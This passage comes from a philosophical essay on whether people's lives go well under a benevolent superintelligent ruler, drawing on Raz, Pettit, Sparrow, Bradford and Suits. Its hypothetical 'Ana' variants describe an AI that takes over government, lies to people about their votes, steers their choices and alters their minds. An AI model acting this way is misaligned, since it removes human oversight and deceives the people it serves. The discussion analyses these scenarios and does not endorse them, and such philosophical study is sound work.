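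That covers goods Ana has but doesn't want. Reshaped Ana's case is the reverse, because she lacks a good and is indifferent to its absence. The list theorist can reply that if she had gone on governing her town, she would have wanted to do it well and been glad when she did, so that better life would have engaged her. A child who has never heard music doesn't miss it, but most people would still say that she is missing something. Anyone who insists that a loss must matter to the person now will have to say that neither the child nor Ana's daughter has lost anything.

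Critics also call objective-list theories elitist, because these theories imply that some people are wrong about what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a theory could be both elitist and true. It also points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold an elitist view of the good life and still oppose all interference in how people live. Even if Ana's daughter would be better off knowing some physics, it doesn't follow that the AI may make her study it.

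## Is autonomy good in itself, and does kind rule destroy it?

Some objective-list theorists count autonomy among the goods. If they are right, Ana may have lost something that friends and physics can't replace. An autonomous person shapes her own life, though only in part, since luck and other people always shape some of it. The AI decides how Ana's town runs, but in the informed variant it leaves her private life to her, so it isn't obvious how much autonomy she has lost.

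### Raz's three conditions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates her.

Raz used two imaginary people to explain what makes a range of options adequate. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can barely move, and his only decisions are ones like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Any mistake could kill her, so she has no time to think about anything but survival. Neither of them is autonomous, because autonomy requires a mix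 of trivial and momentous choices, and each of them has only one kind. The options also have to differ from one another, so a choice among a hundred identical houses is hardly a choice.

Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, points out that nobody pushed the man into the pit, and takes the example to show that bad luck can deprive people of autonomy just as other people can. On this view, being left alone isn't enough to make someone autonomous.

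Like the man in the pit, Informed Ana is safe and well fed and can't change her situation. But she can move to the coast, have another child, leave her husband or spend ten years learning Sanskrit, and some of these choices would shape the rest of her life. The AI has closed off a political career and work that people need, which are options that matter a great deal to her. But an adequate range of options doesn't have to include every option, and someone born far from the sea isn't less autonomous because she can't fish for a living. Ana's life would be much closer to the man's if the AI kept her in a pleasant resort where she decided only what to have for dinner.

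The AI has also made people less like the Hounded Woman. A farmer one bad harvest away from starvation has little time for plans of his own, and many people have lived like that. By Raz's conditions, the AI's rule could leave most people with more autonomy than they have now, though perhaps less than if humans governed themselves with the same technology.

| Variant | Mental abilities | Range of options | Independence |
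|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Intact | Wide in private life, none in government | Intact in private life |
| Managed | Intact | The AI decides which options she sees | Lost |
| Deceived | Intact | The same as informed, though she believes she has more | Reduced, because the AI manipulates her by lying |
| Reshaped | Intact | The same as informed | Reduced, if past tampering counts |

In the managed variant, Ana may have dozens of pastimes to choose from and still fail the independence condition, because the AI selected them to steer her toward a particular choice. But hiding options doesn't always reduce autonomy. Wall gives the example of the sirens, whose song no sailor can resist. A person who never hears it is better able to live as she planned. Similarly, if Ana asks the AI to hide the games she can't stop playing, it is helping her carry out her own plan. Hiding them without asking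 may do her good, but then the AI is following its own plan instead of hers.

The deceived variant resembles another of Wall's cases, in which you deliberate over several options, choose the one you think best, and later learn that it was the only one you had. You made the decision you would have made anyway, but you couldn't have done otherwise. Ana is in this position when she votes for a bus route that the AI has already chosen. The lie also affects her private life, because she gives up her Tuesday evenings to a council that decides nothing.

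Whether reshaped Ana is autonomous depends on whether a person's history matters. If autonomy consisted only in having a well-ordered mind now, she would be fully autonomous. But Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of philosophers deny that a person's current state of mind is enough. On their view, the AI's tampering counts against her autonomy even though she has no complaint about it. It doesn't take away all her autonomy, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, someone can be autonomous in general but not with respect to one trait, like a smoker who runs her own life but can't stop smoking. If the AI removed only Ana's hope for humanity's future, her indifference to who rules isn't her own, but her choice of friends still is.

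### The same pastime, chosen or assigned

Philosophers disagree about why autonomy matters to wellbeing. It may be good in itself, or it may only be useful as a means to other goods. A third possibility is that other goods depend on it, so that friendship or work benefits a person fully only if she chose it.

Suppose Ana tries pottery, chess and the cello, and settles on the cello. Suppose instead the AI gives her a cello and makes no other pastime available, because it knows she would have chosen the cello. She plays equally well in both cases and enjoys it just as much. Is she better off in the first case, where she chose it herself?

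If autonomy is valuable only for its results, it is normally wise to let people choose for themselves, because they usually know their own tastes better than officials do and get better at choosing with practice. These reasons don't apply to Ana, because the AI knows her tastes better than she does and the example stipulates that the results are the same.

Thomas Hurka defended the opposite answer in a 1987 paper, *Why Value Autonomy?* In both cases Ana is responsible for playing the cello. If she chose it from three pastimes, she is also responsible for not throwing pots or playing chess. Hurka thinks it is good for people to shape the world through their intentions, and Ana does more of this when she has a choice. Her choice would therefore have some value even if it made no difference to what she did or felt.

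This explains why the number of options might matter, but it seems to give too much weight to rejecting things. If Ana turned down three hundred instruments almost identical to the cello, she would be responsible for three hundred more facts, but it is hard to believe her life would be much better. Hurka could count only options that differ in ways she cares about, as Raz's condition suggests.

Wall also treats autonomy as a part of wellbeing, but he thinks its value lies in how a person pursues other things. Few people set out to be autonomous. Most try to do things like raise children or run a shop, and they are autonomous if they do so in their own way. Wall imagines someone who happens to lead the life she would have chosen, though she had no say in it. Anyone who thinks her life lacks something must think that living on one's own terms involves more than having what one wants. Wall assumes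 without argument that autonomy is good for people whether or not they value it, so he gives hedonists no reason to change their minds.

Raz thought autonomy valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so a cruel act is no better for being the agent's own idea. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this claim is too strong. Raz also thought that in a society organised around individual choice, where people choose their own careers and spouses, nobody can do well without being autonomous. This argument applies better to Ana than to her daughter. Ana grew up in such a society, but if the AI's rule lasted and people came to expect it to assign their work and friends, her daughter might be able to do well without choosing them.

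The three views lead to different scores. Informed Ana had 60 points out of 100 on Hurka's five goods. Suppose that in the managed variant she has the same pleasures, friendships and so on, but the AI's steering led her to half of them. If autonomy is only useful, her score is still 60. If autonomy is a sixth good worth up to 20 points, and the steering reduces it from 14 to 4, she loses 10. If it is a condition, and goods that the AI picked for her count for half, she loses 15. A stricter version, in which such goods count for nothing, would cost her 30. (All these figures are invented.)

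An even stricter theorist could say that no life is good unless the person chose it, which would put a thoroughly managed life close to the neutral level. But small children choose very little, and many people in arranged marriages love their spouses and live well. More plausibly, a lack of choice reduces the value of some goods, perhaps religion and marriage more than playing the cello.

One argument that autonomy is good in itself is that most people wouldn't let anyone else choose their career or spouse, even someone who would choose better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* gives reasons to doubt that this proves much. People might refuse because they want to feel that they are living their own lives, but someone who makes few choices can have that feeling too. They might want to exercise their reason, but even a slave with no real options can do that. A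 simpler explanation is that nobody has ever met a delegate who reliably chose better.

People also hand over many choices without regret. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) lists songs on Spotify, programmes on Netflix and, increasingly, matches on dating apps, whose users are tired of swiping. Krook attributes this to a human weakness for convenience, but it may equally show that people don't much value choosing for its own sake when the choice is small or tedious. The cello example also has Buscicchi's freebie problem, because Ana loses nothing by choosing, so a preference for choosing doesn't tell us how much enjoyment she should give up for it.

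### The pets of kind owners

On Raz's account, informed Ana keeps most of her personal autonomy, because the AI doesn't interfere with her private life. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that she is still unfree.

His argument comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old republican idea of freedom (named after the tradition of thought, not the American party). For Pettit, a dominated person is unfree even if nobody ever interferes with her. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the people it affects have no control over it. Pettit thinks that if being free only meant that nobody stops you doing what you want, as many people believe, a slave with a gentle master would count as free, although the master could change his mind tomorrow.

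The AI in the test case fits this definition because Ana can't remove or overrule it. Sparrow writes, "The pets of kind owners are still pets". The AI dominates Ana to much the same degree in all four variants, since domination depends on what a ruler could do. The steering in the managed variant is an additional wrong.

Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when this was in their interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same and still be a dictator. It might ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow partly agrees with this, but a government has to do more than listen. Citizens must also be able to check it and, in the last resort, overthrow it, which nobody could do to a superintelligence. Finally, its designers might build it so that it could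 never want to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent at all. If it could harm people but never wanted to, they would still depend on its goodwill.

He also uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, however unequal their wealth. Nobody could do this with a superintelligence. People would have an incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react.

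### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. Sparrow reasons that we should want to be free, that a free person has no master, and that a friendly superintelligence would be our master, so we should not want one to exist. Luck uses "God" in a minimal, philosophical sense, to mean an agent with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly AI, who may never intervene in the world. Many people hope that such a God exists, including some who don't believe it, but if Sparrow is right, they should hope that no such God exists.

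Luck looks for a difference between rule by God and rule by a friendly AI but doesn't find one. Both would be benevolent. God might consult us, but we couldn't overthrow him. A perfectly good God can't want to do evil, yet people don't usually conclude from this that he isn't an agent. Nobody could face either ruler as an equal.

A committed republican could accept the conclusion and hope that there is no God. Luck prefers to reject the premise that we should want to be free without qualification. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI can never act against human interests, and humans, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy or dominate every other civilisation in the galaxy. In a second version, the AI can stop them, and does. This AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks this future is clearly better. He also cites Anca Gheaus, a philosopher who argues that parents should have some power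 to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more than freedom from domination.

Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom rather than the maximum. The right kind of ruler would give people as much freedom as possible, while keeping the power to interfere when doing so was right. It wouldn't interfere to prevent every small wrong. It might stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child too harshly. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would rule this way.

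The AI in the test case falls short of Luck's standard. It makes every important decision, including many that people could make tolerably well for themselves. If it cared about optimal freedom, it would presumably let Ana's council choose the bus routes and step in only if the council tried something monstrous. It would still dominate the town, but Ana would have a say again. The comparison with parents is also limited, because parents usually give up their power as their children grow up, and the AI never does. Luck says he isn't claiming humans are too immature to govern themselves.

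### Unfree, but worse off?

Sparrow's argument supports the claim that domination makes people unfree, but someone can accept that claim and still deny that domination makes people's lives go worse. Luck's galactic example doesn't settle the matter, because he admits that the AI's intervention is better all things considered but doesn't better serve humanity's interests at the time.

Some of what Sparrow describes would clearly make Ana's life worse. Fearing the AI and having to please it are unpleasant, and she can't plan well if she can't predict what it will do. But these harms come from knowing about the domination. Deceived Ana suffers none of them, although the AI dominates her as much as it does informed Ana. Informed Ana might also stop worrying after thirty quiet years.

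Comparing two imaginary towns with identical histories isolates domination itself. In Ana's town, the AI could interfere with private life at any moment but never does. In the second town, the AI's design makes such interference impossible. People in both towns hold the same beliefs about their AI and make the same choices. Republicans will say that only people in the second town are free in their private lives. It is much less obvious that their lives are better. Many people will want to say they are, perhaps because they are thinking of the risk that the AI will change, which the example rules out.

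Raz's conditions don't supply the missing step either, at least if independence means only that nobody coerces or manipulates a person. An AI that could steer Ana's private life but doesn't is neither coercing nor manipulating her. A list theorist could still add freedom from domination to the list as a separate good, or treat domination as one of the deprivations of liberty that Parfit thought might be bad for people. But most people in history have lived under masters, husbands or kings whom they couldn't check, and few philosophers would say that this alone made their lives not worth living. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, so he can't think that this is the worst thing that could happen to us.

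Republicans may not need the claim about wellbeing. According to Luck, Pettit regards freedom as necessary for justice, democracy and sovereignty, so republicans can object to the AI's power on those grounds even if it doesn't reduce Ana's wellbeing.

### Can Ana's choices still be her own?

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that Ana can still have real choices even if the AI can predict everything she does. The argument extends compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if the laws of physics determine everything they do. On this view, physics already fixes and carries out all Ana's actions, yet she still decides to play the cello. If a superintelligence also foresees her decision, or carries it out for her, it gains some influence over what happens without taking away hers.

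An earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, gives the example of an AI that shows you a formal proof of what you are about to do. You can ignore the proof and do something else, in which case the proof was wrong. It controls your behaviour only if you are the sort of person who obeys such proofs.

Both posts accept that an AI could destroy someone's agency by manipulating her or rewriting her brain. To distinguish this from ordinary influence, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* considers the lives a person might have led in which nothing overrides her judgment, perhaps because there are no superintelligences or very skilled swindlers. What she would decide across those lives is the standard for which decisions are legitimately hers. An AI can't work out what Ana would decide without somehow consulting the way she decides, so in that sense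 she always remains necessary.

Readers of the earlier post objected that a superintelligence could control people by controlling their circumstances. If it can predict how Ana will respond to any situation, it can choose a response and arrange the situation that produces it. One reader compared this to a cook who boils a kettle of water without directing each molecule. Another conceded that he would still be making the decisions, but thought they would serve someone else's goals. In a separate LessWrong discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a commenter imagines an AI that arranges for him to sip his water at 10:04:22 rather than three seconds later because this is very slightly better. He calls this a total loss of human control, though not necessarily of human agency.

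The post's author replied that someone under such strong manipulation is in a sense no longer there, so the decisions aren't hers. This defends the principle, but it doesn't show that managed Ana's decisions are her own. The comparison with physics is also weakest in her case, because her ruler arranges her circumstances to get a particular decision from her, while physical laws have no such aim. The argument works much better for informed Ana, whose ruler may know what she will do next but doesn't try to change it.

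It may also apply to collective decisions. Suppose the AI works out what Ana's council would have decided if it were well informed and free of pressure, and does it for that reason. According to the post, people can keep their influence even if they exercise it only in worlds that a superintelligence imagines, so the council would still be governing. By Wall's standard it would not, because its members get what they would have chosen but have no control over whether they get it. If the AI chose different bus routes tomorrow, they couldn't stop it. Wall seems right. Such an AI is better than one that ignores the council, but it doesn't give Ana the say she wanted.

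### Losing the ability to choose

Krook argues that even an AI that acts in everyone's best interests would end human autonomy. He assumes that AI will become much better than people at making decisions. It would then be irrational for people to keep deciding for themselves and getting worse results, so they would hand over more and more decisions. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over a person's life for that person's own good. The singer Britney Spears was under one for 13 years, during which she toured the world, and she told the court that she wanted her life back.

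Spears's father controlled her money and daily schedule, so her case is closer to the managed variant than to the informed one. But Krook's argument suggests that informed Ana might end up in much the same position by her own choice. She might ask the AI what to cook, then whom to invite, then whether to move house, because its answers are always better than hers. Wall distinguishes two ideas of an autonomous life. On the first, it is enough to have chosen one's way of life freely, so Ana remains autonomous even if she hands every decision to the AI. On the second, which Wall assumes, a person must keep making her own decisions, so Ana would give up her autonomy.

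She might also lose the ability to take it back. Krook thinks people who stop making decisions will get worse at it, which would undermine the mental abilities that Raz's account requires. A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* raises the same worry about the compatibilist argument. The evidence so far is thin. Krook cites a Microsoft study of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The study relied on people's own reports about particular tasks and doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill.

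Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An AI that aims to satisfy people's intentions has a reason to change them, since some intentions are easier to satisfy than others. They simulated learners who took advice from truthful AI systems that never coerced them. When the systems could affect the learners' values, those values changed drastically, even if the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The learners are much simpler than Ana, so the result shows how steering could arise without any wish to steer, but not how fast it would happen to people.

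Krook's claim about value is harder to accept. He assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, and supports this with the example of the "happy slave" described by pro-slavery writers in the American South. Many Northerners also took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. A hedonist can accept Douglass's account, because it shows that the slaves were miserable, not that happiness without autonomy is worthless. Krook adds that people without freedom can't be truly happy. If so, autonomy would be necessary for happiness, but it might still not be good in itself.

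His own comparison also suggests that the loss can sometimes be worth it. Krook reports that courts treat conservatorship as a last resort, so they evidently think some people are better off with a guardian. Those people have usually lost much of their ability to decide already. Ana has lost none of hers, so taking her choices away would harm her more. But if she would otherwise die within the year, she would still seem to have something to gain from a managed life.

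## Can people still achieve anything when AI does every task better?

In the informed variant, Ana is still free to do difficult things, such as learning a hard cello piece, climbing a mountain or designing a bridge. But the AI could do any of these better than she can, and nobody is waiting for the result. Whether she can still achieve anything depends on what an achievement is, and how much an achievement benefits her depends on whether its value comes from the effort, the skill or the result. Ana's earlier score for achievement, one of Hurka's five goods, was only 4 out of 20, which may be too low.

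### What counts as an achievement

Much recent work on the subject responds to the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes its product. She summarises her account for general readers in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016).

Difficulty depends on who is doing the task. Tying shoelaces isn't an achievement for most adults, but it is for a man with one arm. Learning to drive is an achievement, while driving to the shops ten years later isn't.

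Competence means understanding one's actions well enough to deserve credit for the outcome. In *Failure*, Bradford gives the example of Charlie, who has never played golf. He swings while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. The hole-in-one isn't his achievement, however hard he tried. But an achievement can involve a good deal of luck, as the development of penicillin did.

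An achievement doesn't have to produce anything of value. Standing on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, yet the first people to climb it achieved something great, while a passenger who reached the same spot by helicopter would have achieved nothing.

Neither condition depends on how well anyone else could do the task. The AI's ability to play a cello piece perfectly doesn't make the piece any easier for Ana or reduce her understanding of her own playing. So on Bradford's account she can achieve a great deal in the informed variant.

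The other variants are less favourable. Suppose deceived Ana spends a difficult winter persuading her council to adopt a flood rule, which takes effect because the AI had already chosen it. Persuading her colleagues is a small achievement, but her work didn't cause the rule, so the rule is no more her achievement than the hole-in-one is Charlie's. In the managed variant, the AI might leave helpful books lying around until she solved a problem she could not have solved alone, and she would then deserve less credit than she thinks.

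### Effort and skill

People usually try to avoid difficulty, so it is an odd thing to value. Bradford explains its value through perfectionism, the view that a good life develops and exercises the capacities central to human nature. She argues that the will is one of these capacities. Difficult activities exercise the will because they take effort. Acting competently also exercises reason, though how well people can exercise practical reason when little depends on it is a separate question. An achievement is worth more if its product is also valuable.

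Strangely, this seems to imply that Ana could improve her life by getting rid of her washing machine, because washing clothes with a washboard is difficult. Bradford replies that people already do similar things when they bake bread or brew beer that they could easily buy. Most people still have no good reason to wash clothes by hand, because they have obligations to meet and better achievements to pursue. Ana has fewer obligations than most people today, which weakens the first part of this reply, but the second part still applies because she could spend the same afternoon practising the cello.

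But if effort were all that mattered, she could make her cello practice more valuable by wearing thick gloves. The gloves would make playing harder without developing her musical ability, so it is hard to believe they would add much value.

In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan reports a related objection from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A brother and sister in Elizabethan England are equally gifted poets. He has time and encouragement, and becomes famous. She has to write between household chores, and her poems are much less good. If difficulty gives an achievement its value, her poems may be worth at least as much as his. Yet her situation seems wrong because it prevented her from developing her gift. Karlan adds the case of a virtuoso violinist who comes into existence, fully skilled, three seconds before a concert and plays Paganini flawlessly. He has never struggled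 with anything, but the performance still looks like an achievement.

These examples suggest that exercising a skill has value apart from the effort it takes. This affects whether Ana should accept the AI's help. With an AI tutor, she might learn in one year what would otherwise take her five, so each piece would take less effort. Karlan thinks this need not reduce what people achieve, because most human skills are far from their physical limits. Once the old pieces became easy, Ana could move on to harder ones.

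### Coming second to a machine

Some people want to be the best at something, not just good at it, and in the test case nobody can be.

Karlan doubts that much of an achievement's value comes from being the best. If only five people ever played the board game Go, and all five played badly, one of them would still be the greatest Go player of all time, but that wouldn't be worth much. And if two superb players played a long series of games that one of them narrowly won, most of the value would be in the games and very little in the final margin. Machines also don't belong in this kind of ranking. A fighter jet can cover 400 metres much faster than any sprinter, but that doesn't diminish the fastest human's achievement.

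One might object that thinking is different, because humans never expected to be the fastest animals but did expect to be the cleverest. Karlan replies that perfectionists value capacities central to human nature, whether or not only humans have them. Reasoning would not become less good for us if we discovered aliens who could reason as well as we do.

Losing to a machine can still harm a person if she wanted to win. In her later work, Bradford argues that many goals are to get one thing rather than another. She imagines an elite runner, Frida, who wants to place in a marathon rather than finish lower down, and an amateur, Georgia, who wants to run at least as fast as last year rather than slower. If Georgia finishes 564th but a minute faster than last year, she has succeeded. Frida would have failed if she finished 564th. Bradford thinks such a failure is bad in itself and not just the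 absence of something good. If a tornado cancelled the race, neither woman would succeed, but neither would suffer the further harm of failing.

If Ana's aim was to be the best bridge designer, human or AI, she fails because the AI is better. On Bradford's view, her life then contains something positively bad, which could move it towards the neutral level. Her neighbours, who never had that ambition, don't suffer this harm. Ana might also escape it by adopting a goal like Georgia's and trying to improve on her own earlier bridges.

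### The cable car, the theorem and the bridge

The AI does affect the value of the product. How much this matters varies from one activity to another.

Suppose Ana climbs a mountain that has a cable car to the summit. She also proves a theorem that the AI proved ten years ago, without looking at the AI's proof, and designs a footbridge that the AI would have designed better.

| Ana's project | Effort and skill | The product | What the machine takes away |
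|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the mountain | Unaffected | Being at the summit | Almost nothing |
| Proving the theorem | Unaffected if she doesn't look at the AI's proof | A proof the world already has, and her own understanding | Being the first to discover it |
| Designing the bridge | Unaffected | A worse bridge than the town could have had | Most of its usefulness to other people |

Ana may reach the summit exhausted and find families eating ice cream on the terrace, which might spoil the moment. But her reason for climbing was never that someone needed her there, and the cable car just adds a way up that she doesn't want to use.

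If the AI has already proved the theorem, she loses the chance to tell the world something new. Her proof may still add something if it is shorter or clearer, although the AI could presumably have found that proof too. But nobody else can understand the theorem for her, and an objective list theory that includes knowledge counts that understanding as valuable in addition to the achievement.

The bridge is different because its main purpose was to get other people across a river. The town would be slightly worse off if it built Ana's design instead of the AI's, but if it doesn't build hers, she has produced only a set of drawings. Her neighbours might be fond of a bridge because she designed it, and the AI can't give them that, but their fondness can justify only a limited number of worse bridges.

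A product can add to an achievement even if it would have existed anyway. Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so the world would have had the theory without Darwin. Yet few people conclude that Darwin achieved little, because he did explain how species evolve. Similarly, if Ana's bridge stands and people cross it, she did get them across. She can take some credit for that, even though they didn't need her. But as far as Darwin knew, nobody had yet solved the problem he was working on, whereas informed Ana knows that a better solution is available whenever the town wants it.

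These differences could change her score for achievement a good deal. Suppose she works hard at several projects. If only effort and skill count, she might earn 16 points out of 20, and her total for the five goods would rise from 60 to 72. If only useful results count, she might earn 2, and her total would fall to 58. If both count equally, she would earn 9 and have a total of 65. (These figures are invented too.)

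Ana could lose most of this even if humans were in charge, but people could then reserve some bridges for human engineers and accept worse bridges.

### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm gave a more pessimistic account in 2021, when they argued that automation creates an "achievement gap" at work. They were writing about what makes work meaningful, but the argument bears on wellbeing if achievement is good for people. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, sets out the four conditions that they use to assess an achievement:

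- the value of the output
- the person's causal contribution to it
- what it costs her to commit herself to it, for example in effort or time
- whether she acts voluntarily

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation undermines the first three conditions. A worker completely replaced by a machine no longer contributes anything. Others keep their jobs but supervise the machines, maintain them or follow their instructions. A picker in an Amazon warehouse, for example, walks a route planned by an algorithm. Danaher and Nyholm think such workers tend to have less valuable tasks, contribute less to the final product and give up less to produce it. They don't rely on the fourth, since automation doesn't usually force anyone to work.

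They give the value of the output more weight than Bradford does, so they judge Ana's bridge more harshly. They judge her climb less harshly, because they allow that a product with no particular value can still be an achievement.

Daniel Tigard replied in the same year that there are no achievement gaps in the sense Danaher and Nyholm intended. They had modelled the idea on the "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine does harm and it seems right to blame someone, but there is nobody it would be right to blame. Tigard argued that praise has no such gap, because it doesn't seem right to praise anybody when a machine has done all the work, and when it does seem right to praise a human, there is someone to praise. As Scripter notes, Tigard still accepts that automation may take away people's opportunities to achieve things. Ana's problem is of this kind. She misses doing useful work,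 and she would still miss it if she learned that Tigard was right about praise.

Scripter's own criticism is about the total amount of achievement. Even if automation removes some achievements, it may not leave people with fewer overall. He describes two ways people might gain.

The first is "achievement spread". If an AI helps ordinary doctors diagnose cancer as accurately as leading specialists, the specialists lose some of their distinction, but many more doctors can save lives. The second is an "achievement swap", in which a machine takes over one task and frees people to do another. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over difficult and tedious calculations, so people in his field could concentrate on designing better models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

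Both depend on people still having something useful to do. A doctor who no longer has to diagnose can spend more time on surgery, but in the test case the AI is also better at surgery. Scripter considers a more extreme example, in which a company's technology lets anyone heal any disease with a touch of the finger. He concedes that healing might then stop being an achievement, and says only that medicine won't be like that in the near or middle term. The test case is even more extreme, since the AI can heal people without any human taking part. Ana can play the cello instead of building bridges, but she can't find another job that people need her to do.

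Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm have misdescribed the warehouse. Walking quickly for hours and finding the right items is still difficult and takes competence, so by Bradford's conditions pickers can achieve as much as before. But they have lost autonomy, because the scanner directs their movements and lets managers monitor them. If Scripter is right, managed Ana might achieve a lot while following the AI's plan for her, and anyone who objects to her life would need a reason other than a lack of achievement.

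### Any goal you like

In 2004 the philosopher Simon Keller defended a view that suits Ana better. He argued that reaching any of their goals is good for a person in one respect, even if the goal is irrational, immoral or harmful to them in other ways.

This view resembles a desire theory, but a person achieves a goal only if her own efforts succeed. If the AI lifts Ana to the summit while she sleeps, it satisfies her desire to be there, but she hasn't achieved her goal of climbing the mountain. An AI therefore can't give people this good just by supplying whatever they want.

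On Keller's view, the cable car, the AI's proof and the AI's better bridge matter only if they affect what Ana was trying to do. She can succeed if her goal was to design a sound bridge, but she fails if it was to design one that her town needed. She can do well under the AI by choosing goals that don't require anyone to need her.

The obvious objection is that some goals are trivial. Ana could decide each morning to peel twelve bananas and succeed every day for two hundred years. It is hard to believe this would make her life go well. Bradford uses nearly the same example to distinguish success from achievement. Peeling a banana is a success, because the person reaches a goal by her own efforts, but it is too easy to be an achievement.

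A defender of Keller's view could say that reaching a goal benefits a person more the more effort she puts into it, so bananas would count for very little. But some trivial goals take a lot of effort, such as memorising the serial number of every lamp post in town. Keller claims only that success is good in one respect, so he can accept that Ana gains something from the lamp posts and would gain much more by spending the time with her daughter. This is believable, but it makes the view less useful as a defence of the test case. If what a person achieves also matters, we need to know whether Ana still has goals worth achieving.

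### A life of games

Bernard Suits thought people would still achieve things, but that all their achievements would be in games. In his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In his fuller definition, a game has four parts. Players aim at a result that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. They may use only certain means. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole. And the players accept the rules because they want to do the activity the rules make possible.

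Ana's climb fits this definition, because she wants to reach the summit but refuses to take the cable car so that she can climb. The theorem fits it as long as she doesn't look up the answer. When she was an engineer, designing a bridge wasn't a game, because she used the best methods available and couldn't avoid the obstacles. If she did the same calculations for her bridge now, it would be a game, because she could avoid every obstacle by asking the AI.

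Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people need and nobody has to do anything for the sake of something else. He claimed that people there would spend their time playing games, and that this shows what is worth doing for its own sake. According to Scripter, Danaher came to a similar conclusion in a later book, where he suggested that people could live meaningful lives by playing games in virtual worlds. Karlan mentions Hurka's view that people should put games off until they have dealt with more pressing problems. In the test case the AI has already dealt with those problems, so Hurka's reason for putting games off doesn't apply to Ana.

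Games can be difficult and take skill to play well, so they offer most of what Bradford values. They also supply the artificial purpose that Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*. But many achievements seem to matter because they answer a need, as in Bradford's own example of stopping a levee from breaking. Suppose two teams work through the night with equal effort and skill. One saves a town from a flood, and the other wins a sandbag-stacking contest. Most people would rather have been on the first team, and not only because they would be glad the town was saved.

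Scripter cites a version of this worry from Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who argue that full automation would take away people's reason to strive as well as their results. Ana used to organise her working life around protecting her town from floods, but she can't sensibly set out to do that if she knows that the AI will protect the town whatever she does. She can still pretend to, or take part in a contest.

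This doesn't prove that games are worthless, and people can still need particular partners for them, as a string quartet needs its cellist. Bradford also counts raising a family and building good relationships, which aren't games, as achievements because they are difficult.

Nobody should wish for floods, but someone can be glad there are none and still think the people who would have fought them have lost an opportunity.

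Suits was uneasy about his utopia too. Two of its inhabitants, John Striver and William Seeker, miss working. Striver takes up carpentry although nobody needs houses, and Seeker does science although the computers already hold all the answers. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people like them deciding that a life of nothing but games is scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves and others that houses built by humans are better and that old scientific problems need solving again. Finally they ban the computers, and in time everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games.

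That solution depends on both self-deception and the power to pass a law. Under the AI, Ana and her neighbours could persuade each other that human bridges are better, but they couldn't ban the alternative.

### Chess, Go and mathematics

Machines already outperform every human at some activities. Computers have been beating the best chess players since the late 1990s, but people have not given up chess. Karlan cites a 2020 report that chess had never been more popular, judging by registrations on the largest chess website. Grandmasters still compete against each other for large prizes. They have learned new openings from computers, and faster forms of the game have become popular.

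The registration figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 2020 the pandemic kept many people at home and a television series about a chess prodigy was a worldwide success. People can also register on a website without spending years trying to master the game. But if losing to computers made people lose interest, chess would be much less popular than it is.

The best-known example on the other side comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean professional Go. His reaction may not be typical either, because very few players have a chance of being the best. In Bradford's terms, Lee had a goal like Frida's,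 while most people who play Go have goals more like Georgia's, which they can still achieve despite AlphaGo.

Mathematics would be a better guide to Ana's case than either game, because mathematicians hope to discover something that other people will use. But AI systems began to produce research-level proofs so recently that nobody can yet know whether mathematicians will keep working on problems that a machine has solved. One hint comes from 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. The computer checked far more cases than a person could, and many mathematicians went on hoping for a proof that people could follow. They evidently wanted to understand why the theorem is true as well as to know that it is. But such a proof would have been new in 1976, whereas in the test case the AI could write one and explain it to anyone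 who asked.

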